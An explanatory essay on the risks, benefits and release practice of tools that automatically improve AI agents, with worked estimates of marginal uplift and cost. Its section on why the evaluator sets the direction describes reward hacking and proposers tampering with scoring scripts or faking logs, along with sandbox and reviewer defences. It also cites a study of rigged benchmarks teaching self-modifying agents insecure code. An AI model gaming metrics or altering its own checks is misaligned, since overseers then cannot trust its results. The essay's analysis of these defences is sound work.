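# Publishing tools that automatically improve AI agents: risks, benefits and release practice

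## What an agent-improvement tool is and what a public release contains

An agent-improvement tool is software that automatically searches for a better-scoring version of an AI agent. It tests the agent on a set of tasks, has a language model write a change to the agent's prompts, tools or code, tests again, and keeps the versions that score better. It repeats this cycle, often dozens of times, without human involvement between rounds. Developers have long done the same work by hand, reading through failed attempts, adjusting an instruction or a piece of code, and rerunning the tests. Since 2025, universities and companies have published such tools, usually with working code that anyone can download and use with their own agent and goal.

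*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of self-improving machines to I. J. Good's 1966 speculation about machines that design more capable successors, and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for real software, so the published tools rely on tests instead, and their results depend on how good the tests are.

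People disagree about whether developers should publish tools that automatically improve AI agents. Code that lets a small shop improve its help desk also lets a criminal improve an agent for fraud, and faster work on agents may speed up AI progress generally. How strong these arguments are depends on what the tools do and what a release contains.

### An agent and the parts around it

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take several steps towards a goal. Suppose an online shop wants software to answer its customers' messages, and a customer complains about a missing parcel. A language model alone takes in text and returns text, so it could write a polite reply but couldn't resolve the complaint. An agent could use tools to look up the order, check the refund policy, issue the refund and write to the customer. After each step, it reads the result and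 chooses the next one, until it has sent an answer.

The harness, which some authors call the scaffold, consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn the model into an agent. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides it into four components. Context management determines what the model sees at each step, such as which earlier messages and order details it sees in the shop example. Agent control sets how many steps the agent may take and stops a command that keeps failing. The action interface defines how the agent acts, for example how it enters a refund in the payment system. Verification checks the work before the agent finishes, for example by comparing the refund with the invoice price.

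A harness can matter as much as the model inside it. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold difference in performance on one benchmark between harnesses around the same model. According to Ren and colleagues, changing the harness is also typically faster and easier to reverse than retraining the model. Most agent-improvement tools therefore rewrite the harness and leave the model unchanged.

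To improve its agent automatically, the shop needs a way to measure whether one version is better than another. It might collect 200 old messages, note the refund an experienced employee would have granted for each, and write a script that compares the agent's decisions with those notes. The tasks and the scoring code together are the evaluator. The proposer is the model or coding agent that reads past results and writes the next candidate version. The improvement loop is the repeated process of testing the agent, proposing a new version, testing that version, and keeping or discarding it. The version kept at the end is the optimised agent. The shop can use, sell or publish that agent, with or without the tool that produced it.

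If the loop tries sixty versions on the same 200 messages and picks the one that scores best, part of its lead will come from luck or from quirks of those messages. The shop should therefore set aside other messages, called held-out tasks, that the loop never uses, and run the final version on them. If the gain disappears on the held-out tasks, the version improved only on the original 200 messages.

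### Meta-Harness step by step

Lee and colleagues, a group from Stanford, MIT and the company KRAFTON, published Meta-Harness in March 2026. They state the goal of the search as a formula, which in simplified notation reads:

$$J(H) = \underset{x \in \mathcal{X}}{\mathbb{E}} \big[\, r(\tau_H, x) \,\big], \qquad J(H^*) = \max_{H} J(H)$$

Here H is a harness around a fixed language model, and J(H) is the average score the model earns in that harness (𝔼 denotes the average). A single task, such as one customer's message, is x, and 𝒳 is the range of tasks the agent will face. Running the model in the harness on x produces a trajectory, the full record of what the agent read, did and answered, written as τ indexed by the harness. The reward function r gives this record a score. H* is the harness with the highest average score. When there are two goals, such as high accuracy and less text for the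 model to read, the tool keeps the Pareto frontier, which is the set of harnesses that no other candidate can beat on one goal without doing worse on the other.

The tool can't compute an average over every message that customers might send, so it uses a limited search set instead. The run begins with a few existing harnesses. The tool scores each one on the search set and saves its source code, scores and execution traces in a separate folder. The traces include every prompt, tool call, model output and change of state.

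For the proposer, Lee and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Opus 4.6. A short instruction file specifies where to write new harnesses, how to inspect the old ones and which files to leave unchanged. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026), which describes a related system, prints a condensed version of such instructions. They give the success rate of the starting harness, call for one new mechanism that solves more tasks than the current best version, and present the earlier attempts as "evidence, not a mandate". In Meta-Harness, the proposer searches the folders with ordinary command-line tools instead of receiving a summary of past results. In the run on coding tasks, it opened a median of 82 files per round, split about evenly between the code of earlier harnesses and their traces.

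The proposer writes one or more new harnesses, which in these experiments are single Python files, and a quick check removes those that do not run. A separate program scores the rest on the search set and stores the results in new folders for the next round. The proposer may build on any earlier version. After the last round, the harnesses on the frontier are scored on test tasks whose results the proposer has never seen. A typical run evaluated about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and took a few hours.

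In one round for the shop, the traces might show that the agent often grants refunds for goods that the policy excludes, because it reads the policy only after it has promised the refund. The proposer then moves the policy lookup to the start. The new version grants fewer wrong refunds on the search set, and its folder is added to the others.

The log of the coding run records six failed attempts before the best one. The starting harness solved 64.4% of the tasks. The first two candidates repaired plausible bugs but fell to 58.9% and 57.8%. The proposer then identified a new prompt in both that told the agent to clean up after itself, and found that the agent had been deleting things it still needed. It tried the repairs without the prompt, which lost only about one point. After three more failures, it stopped altering the control code and instead gave the agent a snapshot of its working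 environment before the first step, listing the available files, programming languages and installers. This seventh attempt, about 80 lines of code, was the best of the run.

A proposer that sees only scores could not have found the faulty prompt that way, and Lee and colleagues tested how much the traces contribute. On text classification, a proposer with access to code and scores produced candidates with a median accuracy of 34.6% and a best of 41.3%. Adding summaries written by a language model changed little, with a median of 34.9% and a best of 38.7%. With the raw traces, the median rose to 50.0% and the best to 56.7%, so the median candidate with traces beat the best one without them. The comparison covers one kind of task and one proposer, but the large gap suggests that records of how an agent failed help the proposer far more than scores alone.

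The final results are good but uneven. In text classification, the model had to predict criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the ingredients of chemical reactions from their products. The optimised harness averaged 48.6% on the test sets, 7.7 points above the best hand-designed rival, and added less than a quarter as much text to the model's prompt. Most of the gain came from the legal cases, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On the chemical reactions, the new harness was two points worse. On nine further datasets not used in the search, it averaged 73.1% against 70.2%. One of the nine, a set of questions from bank customers, is the closest in the study to the shop's problem. On that dataset, a plain prompt with 32 examples scored 86.0% and the harness scored 82.7%.

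In mathematics, Lee and colleagues used the search to design a way of looking up similar solved problems in a collection of more than 500,000. On 200 new problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the resulting harness raised average accuracy across five models by 4.7 points compared with no lookup, and by 1.3 points compared with a standard keyword search. They describe all five models as held-out, although one had been used to select the harness. That model gained only 3.0 points, so including it did not inflate the 4.7-point average.

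The coding result is weaker evidence because the search and the final test used the same tasks, the 89 difficult command-line tasks in TerminalBench-2. The optimised harness reached 76.4% with Opus 4.6, while the hand-built harness it started from had a published score of 74.7%. Lee and colleagues defend the overlap as common practice on a benchmark too small and costly to split, and they checked the code for answers to specific tasks. Even so, the result shows only that a loop can match expert tuning on the tasks used in its search, not how well the agent would do on others. *SoL-Pi* (2026), a later tool of the same family, cites work that found limited gains on held-out tasks and warned that such overlap overstates improvement.

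### What different tools may rewrite

Tools differ in how they search. *HarnessFlow* (2026), for example, adds a tree search that picks which earlier version to extend, a choice that Meta-Harness leaves to the proposer. A more important difference is how much the loop may rewrite. This is one of two features that *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models optimise harnesses, uses to classify tools.

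In the narrowest tools, the loop changes only wording. GEPA, a prompt optimiser from 2025, rewrites the instructions inside a program without changing the program's structure. For the shop, it might turn "be helpful" into a precise rule about when to apologise and when to refund. *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026), a tool from Cisco, also starts with prompts, but its loop can move on to settings and then to the program's structure when there is evidence in the logs that wording is not the problem. In a comparison on six benchmarks with three models each, FAPO beat GEPA in 15 of 18 cases, and its average lead across all 18 was 14.1 points. Its freedom to change more than prompts explains much of that lead. FAPO's average advantage was 33.8 points in the six cases where it changed the structure and about four points in the other twelve.

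*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), like Meta-Harness, edits the harness as a whole, but it differs in needing no stronger model to propose the edits. The agent's own model sorts its failures into recurring patterns and suggests several small edits, each aimed at one pattern. The loop accepts an edit if the score rises on at least one of two sets of tasks and falls on neither. Scores improved in all nine pairings of three models with three benchmarks. With MiniMax M2.5, for instance, success on one set of terminal tasks rose from 40.5% to 61.9%. The paper calls this set held-out because the proposer never sees its traces. However, its scores help determine which edits survive, so it is not strictly held out, and the true gain may be smaller.

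In autoresearch, a March 2026 project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a coding agent tries to improve something different, the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. The repository has three files that matter (Karpathy, 2026, *autoresearch*). The agent may edit only the training script. A second file, which holds the data preparation and scoring code, stays fixed. The third contains plain-language instructions that the human user writes and revises. Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes and produces a single score for how well it predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise discards it. This allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night.

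In autoresearch, an agent proposes changes to improve a training script. It became a pattern for improving agents when others adapted it. Superagentic AI publishes a library for optimising the files that steer coding agents, and names autoresearch as a reference for its keep-or-discard loop and its narrow limits on what may change. Haldar's *Meta-Harness*, a blog post on the Stanford paper, describes that work as an attempt to do for harnesses what autoresearch did for training. *SoL-Pi* applies what it calls auto-research loops directly to an agent's harness, to look for versions that use fewer tokens without solving fewer tasks.

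The tools with the widest scope can rewrite the improver itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one simple coding agent and lets it edit its own code. In each round, the tool picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favoring those with higher scores and fewer working offspring. The parent analyzes the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and programs it into a copy of itself. The tool tests the copy on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well. It archives every copy that can still edit code, even one that scores below its parent, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one later. Because the agent changes itself by programming, becoming a better programmer should also make it better at improving itself.

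Over 80 rounds with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent went from fixing 20% of the bugs in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, to fixing 50%. The run took about two weeks. In a comparison run where the first agent did all the editing, progress levelled off early, which supports the idea that the agent in the main run had become better at improving itself. Results on the second benchmark, Polyglot, show why the agent also needs to be tested on tasks not used in the search. Its score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set.

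This design has a limit when the agent's task is not programming. Learning to handle complaints, for example, would not teach a customer-service agent to program, so it would not get better at rewriting itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by combining two agents in one program. One does the task, and the other rewrites the program and can also change its own code. In the experiments, the rewriting agent added a tracker for the scores of past versions and a notebook of conclusions from earlier rounds. On predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, the test score rose from 0.0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for a hand-built reviewer. The initial score was zero because the answers were in the wrong format, so the increase overstates how much the agent learned.

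The more telling experiment moved the improved rewriting agent to a new subject, grading olympiad mathematics. Within 50 rounds it raised a basic agent's score from 0.0 to 0.620, while the original rewriting agent's median was 0.0, so what it had learned about improving agents carried over. According to the paper, these results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, the program could not change how agents were scored or how parents were chosen, which was also true of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

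### What a release contains, and what the user must add

When a developer publishes an agent-improvement tool, the release may include any of the following parts.

| Part | What the recipient gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The method, settings and results, from which a skilled team could rebuild the loop | Lee and colleagues give pseudocode and practical tips for new subjects |
| Loop code | The program that runs the cycle and calls the proposer | Kassianik and colleagues publish a shared engine that serves many tasks |
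| Evaluator adapters | Code that connects the loop to particular tasks and scores | The Meta-Harness code comes with two worked experiments |
| Optimised agent | The product of a finished run, ready to use without any search | Lee and colleagues keep their terminal harness in a repository of its own |
| Run logs | Past candidates with their scores, changes and failures | The Hyperagents repository holds the logs of all experiments |

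These parts are useful to different people. Someone who wants a better terminal agent needs only the optimised agent, while the loop is for someone with a new goal, who would have little use for an agent tuned to another job. The test with and without traces suggests that logs are useful as more than documentation. Lee and colleagues advise users to convert any relevant records into the tool's folder format so that a new search can draw on earlier results. Published logs could be used this way.

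Published code is not always a finished product. In *Meta-Harness*, a review of the repository, zby found a cleaned-up paper release built around two experiments rather than a reusable package, though it includes a guide for adapting the examples to new subjects. Autoresearch is deliberately minimal. FAPO gives each new task a workspace with a fixed layout, which contains the instructions, examples, scoring rule, current prompts and a list of permitted changes. Developers can also publish only some parts of a tool or open it only to selected users. A restricted release is any such arrangement between publishing the full working code and keeping the tool private.

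Even with a complete release, the user still has to find a model, an evaluator and money for computing. The loop needs a model inside the agent and a model as proposer. For text classification, Lee and colleagues used an open-weight model in the agent and a commercial model on Anthropic's servers as the proposer. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them without the developer's supervision. Self-Harness shows that one model can fill both roles, and all three models in that study are open-weight. A user who follows this method on rented machines doesn't need any AI company's permission to run any part of the loop.

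Costs vary with the task. Lee and colleagues recommend a search set small enough for about 50 full evaluations, and used 50 to 100 examples for classification. At that size, the agent makes 2,500 to 5,000 attempts. If the shop rented its model, it would have to pay for each attempt, as well as for the proposer's reading. Longer tasks cost far more. In Lee and colleagues' most demanding setting, a single evaluation generated up to 10 million tokens of records. Autoresearch needs one graphics processor for a night.

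The evaluator takes the most thought. The shop's 200 messages must be hard enough that the present agent fails on many of them, or the search will have no room to improve it. Someone must decide the right answer to each message. Scoring must also be automatic, because the loop will run it thousands of times. Haldar says that a single, unambiguous measure is what makes autoresearch possible, but many goals that people care about have no such measure.

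### Why the evaluator sets the direction

The loop code contains nothing about customers, refunds or honesty. In the formula for Meta-Harness, only the range of tasks 𝒳 and the reward function r depend on the user's purpose. With a different 𝒳 and r, the same program searches for a different agent. FAPO's published experiments used the same engine for tasks ranging from trivia questions to classifying software vulnerabilities, where it raised the accuracy of one security model by 7.1 points.

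This is why a poorly chosen score does damage. If the shop rewards its agent for closing conversations quickly, the search will favour versions that cut customers off. If it counts satisfied customers, a version that refunds everybody will score well. This is called metric gaming, or reward hacking: the score rises without the task being done better. This requires no intent on the proposer's part, because selection among dozens of candidates favours whatever the score rewards. The paper-reviewing task in Hyperagents has a similar gap between the score and the task. Zhang and colleagues scored agents on whether they predicted the conference's decision, and they point out that this does not measure whether an agent writes good reviews.

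A proposer can also tamper with the score directly, by changing the scoring script or inventing log entries. Shah and Kathrotia therefore advise developers to keep the scoring code and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, the isolated environment that limits what generated code can reach or damage. FAPO has a separate reviewing agent check each change for leaked data and tampering with the scorer. These measures help protect the evaluator from tampering, but they cannot fix one that measures the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in Hyperagents, where the training score could still be gamed even though the test tasks were kept out of reach.

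The same dependence can work in the user's favour. Shah and Kathrotia define the search as finding the best-scoring harness that stays within a token budget and does no worse than the original on a separate set of tasks. The shop could fill that set with messages that try to extract other customers' addresses, so that the search rejects any version that is faster but leaks more data. In the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues warn that a loop could amplify misbehaviour over successive generations if the benchmark overlooks safety. They also report a first attempt to use the loop on a safety problem, the tendency of models to make things up.

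After a public release, the developer no longer controls which of these uses becomes most common, because the person who downloads the code chooses the task and the score. The adapters in the repository show how to connect them.

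## How much a release adds to what people could already do

Many of the people who download an agent-improvement tool could have improved their agents without it. A shop, for example, might have asked an employee to read its agent's failed conversations and adjust the instructions, or used a tool that someone else had published. The marginal uplift of a release is what it lets users, including criminals, do beyond what they could do with the best available substitute. For the shop, this is the difference between its results with the tool and the results it would have had anyway.

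The idea of marginal risk comes from the debate about open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as the extra risk of intentional misuse these models create compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search. In their example about biological weapons, an open model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but anyone can find the same information on the internet. An estimate that counts everything the model explains will therefore show a much larger risk than one that leaves out what a web search would find.

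Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for analysing how much a release adds to existing risk. For a gang that wants a better agent for writing scam messages, the analyst would first describe the threat and the gang's resources, then establish how much scamming already happens and how well existing defences such as spam filters work. The next steps are to look for evidence that the release would make scamming worse, assess how easily defenders could adapt, and state the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

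"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (February 2024) assessed the marginal risk of open models in two trial analyses. It judged the risk to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. It judged the risk to be considerable for sexualised images of real people made without their consent. The judgement on vulnerabilities assumed that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attackers and defenders, so it can't be applied to the models of 2026 without rechecking that assumption.

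How much a release adds also depends on what people would otherwise use. For text classification, Lee and colleagues compared Meta-Harness with two earlier search tools, OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover, giving each the same proposer and the same number of evaluations. Meta-Harness matched their best accuracy with a tenth of the evaluations, and its final accuracy was more than 10 points higher. It gained 21.2 points over a plain prompt without examples, but only 7.7 over the best hand-designed harness.

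### A simple estimate

Three quantities give a rough size for the marginal uplift U of a release:

$$U = N \times g \times T$$

N is the number of people who use the release for a given purpose, g is the average gain per user per month over the best substitute, and T is the number of months before an equally good substitute becomes available. The figures in the following examples are invented.

Suppose 2,000 shops use a newly published tool to improve their help desk agents. Each shop saves $500 a month with the tool but would have saved $200 by tuning its agent by hand, so the tool adds $300 a month. If an equally good substitute appears after six months, the release is worth 2,000 × $300 × 6, or $3.6 million, to the shops.

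Now suppose 30 fraud groups use the same tool. Each would have stolen an extra $6,000 a month with a hand-tuned agent, and steals an extra $10,000 with the tool, a gain of $4,000. Over the same six months, the release adds 30 × $4,000 × 6, or $720,000, to what they steal. The results change a good deal with the assumptions:

| Invented case | Benefit to shops | Added fraud |
|---|---|---|
| An equal substitute appears after six months | $3.6 million | $720,000 |
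| An equal substitute appears after one month | $600,000 | $120,000 |
| Fraud groups rebuild the tool in two weeks, while shops wait six months for a substitute | $3.6 million | $60,000 |
| The tool is so easy to use that 600 fraud groups adopt it, with a substitute after six months | $3.6 million | $14.4 million |

If a substitute would soon appear anyway, the benefit and the harm of a release shrink in the same proportion. People who argue that withholding a tool achieves nothing because a copy will follow within weeks must therefore accept that publishing it achieves little either, unless the copy reaches honest and dishonest users at different times. Users' skill also matters, as the last two cases show. If the criminals can all program, a release adds little to what they can do but a lot to what the shops can do. If easy installation attracts hundreds of groups that could never have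 built the tool, the harm can exceed the benefit.

The estimate is crude. It uses averages, so it would miss a single user who did enormous damage. It also covers only the period before a substitute arrives, although a group that grew rich in those first six months may do more harm later. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh benefits against risks and does not cover unforeseen risks. A dollar saved by a shop does not compensate the person who lost a dollar to fraud, so benefits and harms are less comparable than they look when both are expressed in dollars.

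### The argument that others will rebuild it

One defence of release is that withholding a tool is pointless because others will rebuild it. The argument depends on four claims:

1. Other people can build the tool from what is already public.
2. At least one of them will soon do so and publish the result.
3. The rebuilt tool will be about as useful as the original, to the same people.
4. The delay that withholding buys is not worth its cost.

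Two cases with known dates bear on the first two claims. AlphaEvolve is closely related to agent-improvement tools. It uses language models to rewrite a program and builds on the versions that score best on automated tests. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), published on 14 May, described the parts of this loop and its results. It included no code for the tool, only a plan to give selected academics early access. The repository for OpenEvolve, an open rebuild, dates from the next day, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. OpenEvolve's developer, who goes by codelion, presented the tool on 20 May in *OpenEvolve* (2025), with the same four main components as in Google's diagram.

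Google took much longer to open its own version, AlphaEvolve. It began a private preview for cloud customers on 9 December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and opened general access on 9 July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026). By then OpenEvolve had been public for nearly 14 months.

The second case is Meta-Harness. Lee and colleagues submitted their paper on 30 March 2026, and its first version linked to the optimised harness for terminal tasks but not to the loop that had produced it. On 2 April, Superagentic AI first uploaded an unofficial package called metaharness to the Python software catalogue PyPI. PyPI (2026) lists five more versions by 1 May. Judging by the repository's age in SourcePulse's *meta-harness by stanford-iris-lab*, the official loop code also dates from about April, so it is unclear whether it or the unofficial package came first.

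Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved sharply. This is another reason to expect such speed, because if a new generation of models makes a tool possible, many teams will be able to build it at about the same time.

*We Rebuilt a Research Paper's Self-Tuning Loop in 110 Lines* (Churchill, 2026), a note dated 26 August 2026, describes a later and even smaller rebuild. It reduces Cisco's FAPO and a similar system to a bare improvement loop that rewrites a single prompt. In the demonstration, a prompt that asked for explanations failed all six yes-or-no questions because the scorer accepted only one-word answers. One rewrite raised the score from 0 to 100. Churchill is a vendor writing on the company's own website, and acknowledges that the task was trivial. Still, the demonstration shows that anyone who can program can build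 the basic loop.

In all three cases the rebuilder worked from a published description, and FAPO's full code was also public. According to the AlphaEvolve announcement, a scheduling rule found by the tool had already been running in Google's data centres for more than a year, but work on the open version didn't begin until the day after Google described the tool. These cases support the claim that others can rebuild a tool from a detailed paper, and will do so within days. They don't show that others would have arrived at the same design without the paper. They are also the easiest cases to find, because a tool that nobody described or rebuilt leaves no public trace.

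### What a rebuild may lack

The evidence that a rebuild is as useful as the original is weaker. OpenEvolve's best-known result is on a puzzle from the AlphaEvolve paper, where the goal is to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. OpenEvolve reached 2.634, against AlphaEvolve's 2.635, but only after its developer intervened. After 100 generations the sum was about 2.32. The developer then changed the search settings and rewrote the instructions to suggest optimisation techniques, and the loop found its best method in this second phase.

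The rebuild's only other example was a small exercise in finding the lowest point of a function. Google DeepMind had applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on the best known solutions in about a fifth of them. Matching AlphaEvolve on one puzzle does not show that the rebuild could have done the same.

Superagentic AI built an unofficial version of Meta-Harness. Its *Alignment With Official Meta-Harness* compares that package with the Stanford release and names several gaps. The package did not clearly separate the tasks used in the search from the held-out tasks, and it had limited support for trying several candidates at once or balancing several goals. Superagentic AI then filled most of these gaps using ideas from the official release. The official code therefore added something even though a substitute already existed, partly because it improved the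 substitute.

Some of what makes a tool work may also be missing from its paper. In a review of the official code, zby found that much of the tool's performance depends on the proposer's instruction files, which specify how many candidates to write, which records to read and how to avoid overfitting. Anyone rebuilding the tool from the paper alone would have to work these details out again. Churchill's short program leaves out even more, because it changes only prompts, while much of FAPO's lead over GEPA came from changing a program's structure.

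A rebuild can also be more useful than the original. According to Superagentic AI's *Official Repo Comparison*, the Stanford repository is for researchers who want to repeat the experiments or start on a new subject, while the unofficial package is for everyday production work. PyPI's *metaharness*, the package's catalogue page, lists a one-line installation command, templates for new projects and commands for comparing runs. According to SourcePulse, the developers of the official code had checked only that it ran.

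Such packaging matters because most users would never rebuild anything. SourcePulse's *openevolve by algorithmicsuperintelligence* records 5,077 stars for OpenEvolve about eight months after its creation. Stars are bookmarks, so they are a poor count of users, but very few of the people who starred it are likely to have written such a tool themselves. Their best substitute is another tool they can install. A paper is no substitute for them, even if a skilled team could turn it into code in three days.

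Sexualised images are a real example of how making something easier can cause harm. People had long been able to make them with Photoshop, but once someone shared an open model adapted for the purpose, people without any expertise could make them far more easily. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable partly because of this change.

The argument that someone else will soon publish an equal tool can also become self-fulfilling when several developers use it at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five other teams each have an independent 30% chance of publishing an equal tool within six months. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so a sixth team that holds its tool back will probably achieve nothing. But the 30% depends on the teams' own decisions. If they were more cautious and each had only a 5% chance of publishing, the chance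 that none did would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and the sixth team's restraint would usually work. Every team may therefore publish because it expects another to, even if each would have preferred that nobody did.

This does not refute a developer who correctly predicts what the others will do, but it means that the prediction doesn't justify what the group does as a whole, and that agreements between developers could change the outcome. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a risk analysis can identify these opportunities to coordinate but doesn't make coordination happen.

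Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts and what people do with the time. Three days, as with the metaharness package, would hardly give anyone time to prepare. Several months might let defenders test the tool against their own systems, but honest users would have to wait too. The argument is strongest for a simple loop whose design is already public, such as the one Churchill rebuilt. It is much weaker for a polished tool with tested instructions, or for a method its developer has not yet described.

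### Which models can drive the loop

The estimate assumes that anyone who downloads a tool can run it successfully. Success also requires a model good enough to write useful changes, and for some people the model may be harder to get than the code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) provides the best evidence on this point, although its subject was whether a rigged benchmark could teach self-modifying agents to write insecure code. The study required getting three published tools to work with several models.

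Roesner and Kohno first tried running Hyperagents with three open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. None produced useful improvements, and the code changes they proposed were either empty or broken. Roesner and Kohno therefore ran all their Hyperagents experiments with Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, which could operate the tool.

The same models did better with two other tools. With the Darwin Gödel Machine, both gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-397B could handle the self-improvement step, while the much smaller gpt-oss-20b produced broken changes. With the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which rewrites the instructions of its own coding agent, Qwen3.5-397B succeeded but gpt-oss-120b did not.

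| Tool | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3.5-397B | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| SICA | No | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Hyperagents | No | No | No | Yes |

Roesner and Kohno suggest that instructions explain the difference between the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA. The Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions list specific mistakes to avoid, while SICA's only ask the model to make the agent better at writing code, which seems to have given the weaker model too little guidance. Hyperagents' instructions are similarly open-ended. If this explanation is right, detailed instructions can partly make up for a weaker model, and they may be the part of a release that adds most for people who have only a weaker one.

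A model must also use the valid changes it writes. In the runs on the Darwin Gödel Machine, gpt-oss-120b wrote new helper tools for itself but never used them when solving tasks. Results from the unofficial metaharness package show a similar gap between models. OpenAI's hosted coding agent, Codex, solved both of the package's realistic example tasks in one round. The package's records show a solution to only one of the two with gpt-oss-120b running locally, and gpt-oss-20b ran out of time.

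The release of Hyperagents therefore added little, at the time of these tests, for someone limited to the three open-weight models. A fraud group that avoided commercial services for fear of being noticed by the provider would have downloaded a loop that produced broken code, while a shop with an Anthropic account could have used the same loop straight away. This difference favours honest users only to the extent that providers can recognise dishonest ones. Kapoor and colleagues raise this difficulty for vulnerability searches, where a provider sees every request but must still work out which are malicious.

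The finding comes from preliminary tests, and Roesner and Kohno do not report how many attempts they made with each model. They also note that the original Hyperagents study used an older Anthropic model, Sonnet 3.5, for one set of coding tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which they call frontier-class, may therefore have failed more because it fits the tool's prompts and code poorly than because it lacks general ability. A competent programmer might be able to fix that. A group that can't run Hyperagents can also use another tool, such as Self-Harness, which worked with open-weight models alone.

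The uplift from code that is already public will also change as open-weight models improve. Once an open-weight model can do what Sonnet 4.5 did in these tests, everyone who has kept a copy of Hyperagents will be able to run it without a commercial provider. For these users, g in the estimate would rise from near zero long after the release date. The developer could not prevent this by withdrawing the tool, because nobody can recall copies of published code, just as Kapoor and colleagues point out for published models.

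Better models also improve the alternatives to a published tool. A sufficiently capable coding agent could write its own improvement loop from a short description, and the tool would then add little. The tool may therefore add the most during the period when open-weight models can follow a well-made loop but can't yet design one. A developer who tests a tool only with the models available at release could miss that period.

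## The case for release: cost, access, outside scrutiny and defence

Releasing tools that automatically improve AI agents could make agents cheaper and available to more people, let outsiders find faults, improve safety research, and strengthen defences against attack. Each argument depends on different evidence, so a developer could accept one and reject the others.

### Cheaper agents

Companies often run their agents on the largest commercial models and pay for every task. A small model costs far less but makes more mistakes. If an improvement loop can adapt the harness until the small model does the job, the company saves money on every later task. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* on seven kinds of routine work, including approving equipment budgets, auditing attendance records and managing an online shop.

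They used three open-weight models small enough to run on a company's own machines. For each pairing of a model and a task, a proposer running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read the records of failed attempts and rewrote the harness. The proposer worked from a fifth of the examples, the loop used another fifth to choose between versions, and the rest served as held-out tasks. For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro itself on the same work in a generic harness. The best of the small models, Gemma 4 26B, had these results on the held-out tasks:

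| Task | Gemma, generic harness | Gemma, optimised harness | Gemini, generic harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget approval | 75.0% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Anomaly detection | 5.0% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Stock alerts | 5.0% | 58.9% | 86.7% |
| Website management | 1.1% | 45.6% | 76.7% |
| Average of all seven tasks | 31.4% | 80.2% | 89.7% |
| Average cost per attempt | $0.04 | $0.07 | $1.74 |

On average, the optimised Gemma agent reached about 89% of Gemini's accuracy at 4% of the cost. The changes were simple. In budget approval, the loop replaced the general instructions with a step-by-step plan, removed tools the agent didn't need, and added a check that stopped it from sending the same message twice. The harness had to give Gemma a procedure that Gemini could work out unaided.

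The new harness significantly improved results in 16 of 21 pairings across the three small models, and in seven of them it closed the gap with Gemini. It worked best on repetitive tasks. When Yang and colleagues made two tasks more varied, accuracy with an optimised harness fell from 89.1% to 68.0%. The weakest model, Ministral 3 8B, averaged only 25.0% after optimisation and still failed every example of two tasks. A harness tuned for one small model also didn't transfer cleanly to another, so a company that changes models has to run the search again. Gemini never received an optimised harness, so the study shows what a company could save by replacing a generic agent, but not that small models match large ones when both are tuned.

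The company pays for the search once, and the saving recurs. If C is the cost of the search, the number of tasks n needed to recover it is

$$n = \frac{C}{c_{\text{large}} - c_{\text{small}}}$$

where the two costs below the line are what each agent spends per task. Yang and colleagues limited each search to $20 and calculated that the average saving repays this after 13 tasks. The average hides a wide range. On stock alerts, Gemini cost $5.79 per task and the optimised Gemma agent nine cents, so the search pays for itself after four tasks. On budget approval the saving is only 20 cents, and recovering $20 takes about 100 tasks. They also ran every search three times and kept the best result, which triples C for anyone who follows their method exactly.

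### Who gains when evaluation is the main expense

The $20 doesn't include the work of preparing the examples. Suppose an employee spends ten hours, at $30 an hour, collecting past budget requests and noting the right decision for each. With three searches, C is then $360, and the company needs about 1,800 tasks to recover it. That takes less than a week for a firm that handles 10,000 requests a month, but three years for a small shop that handles 50.

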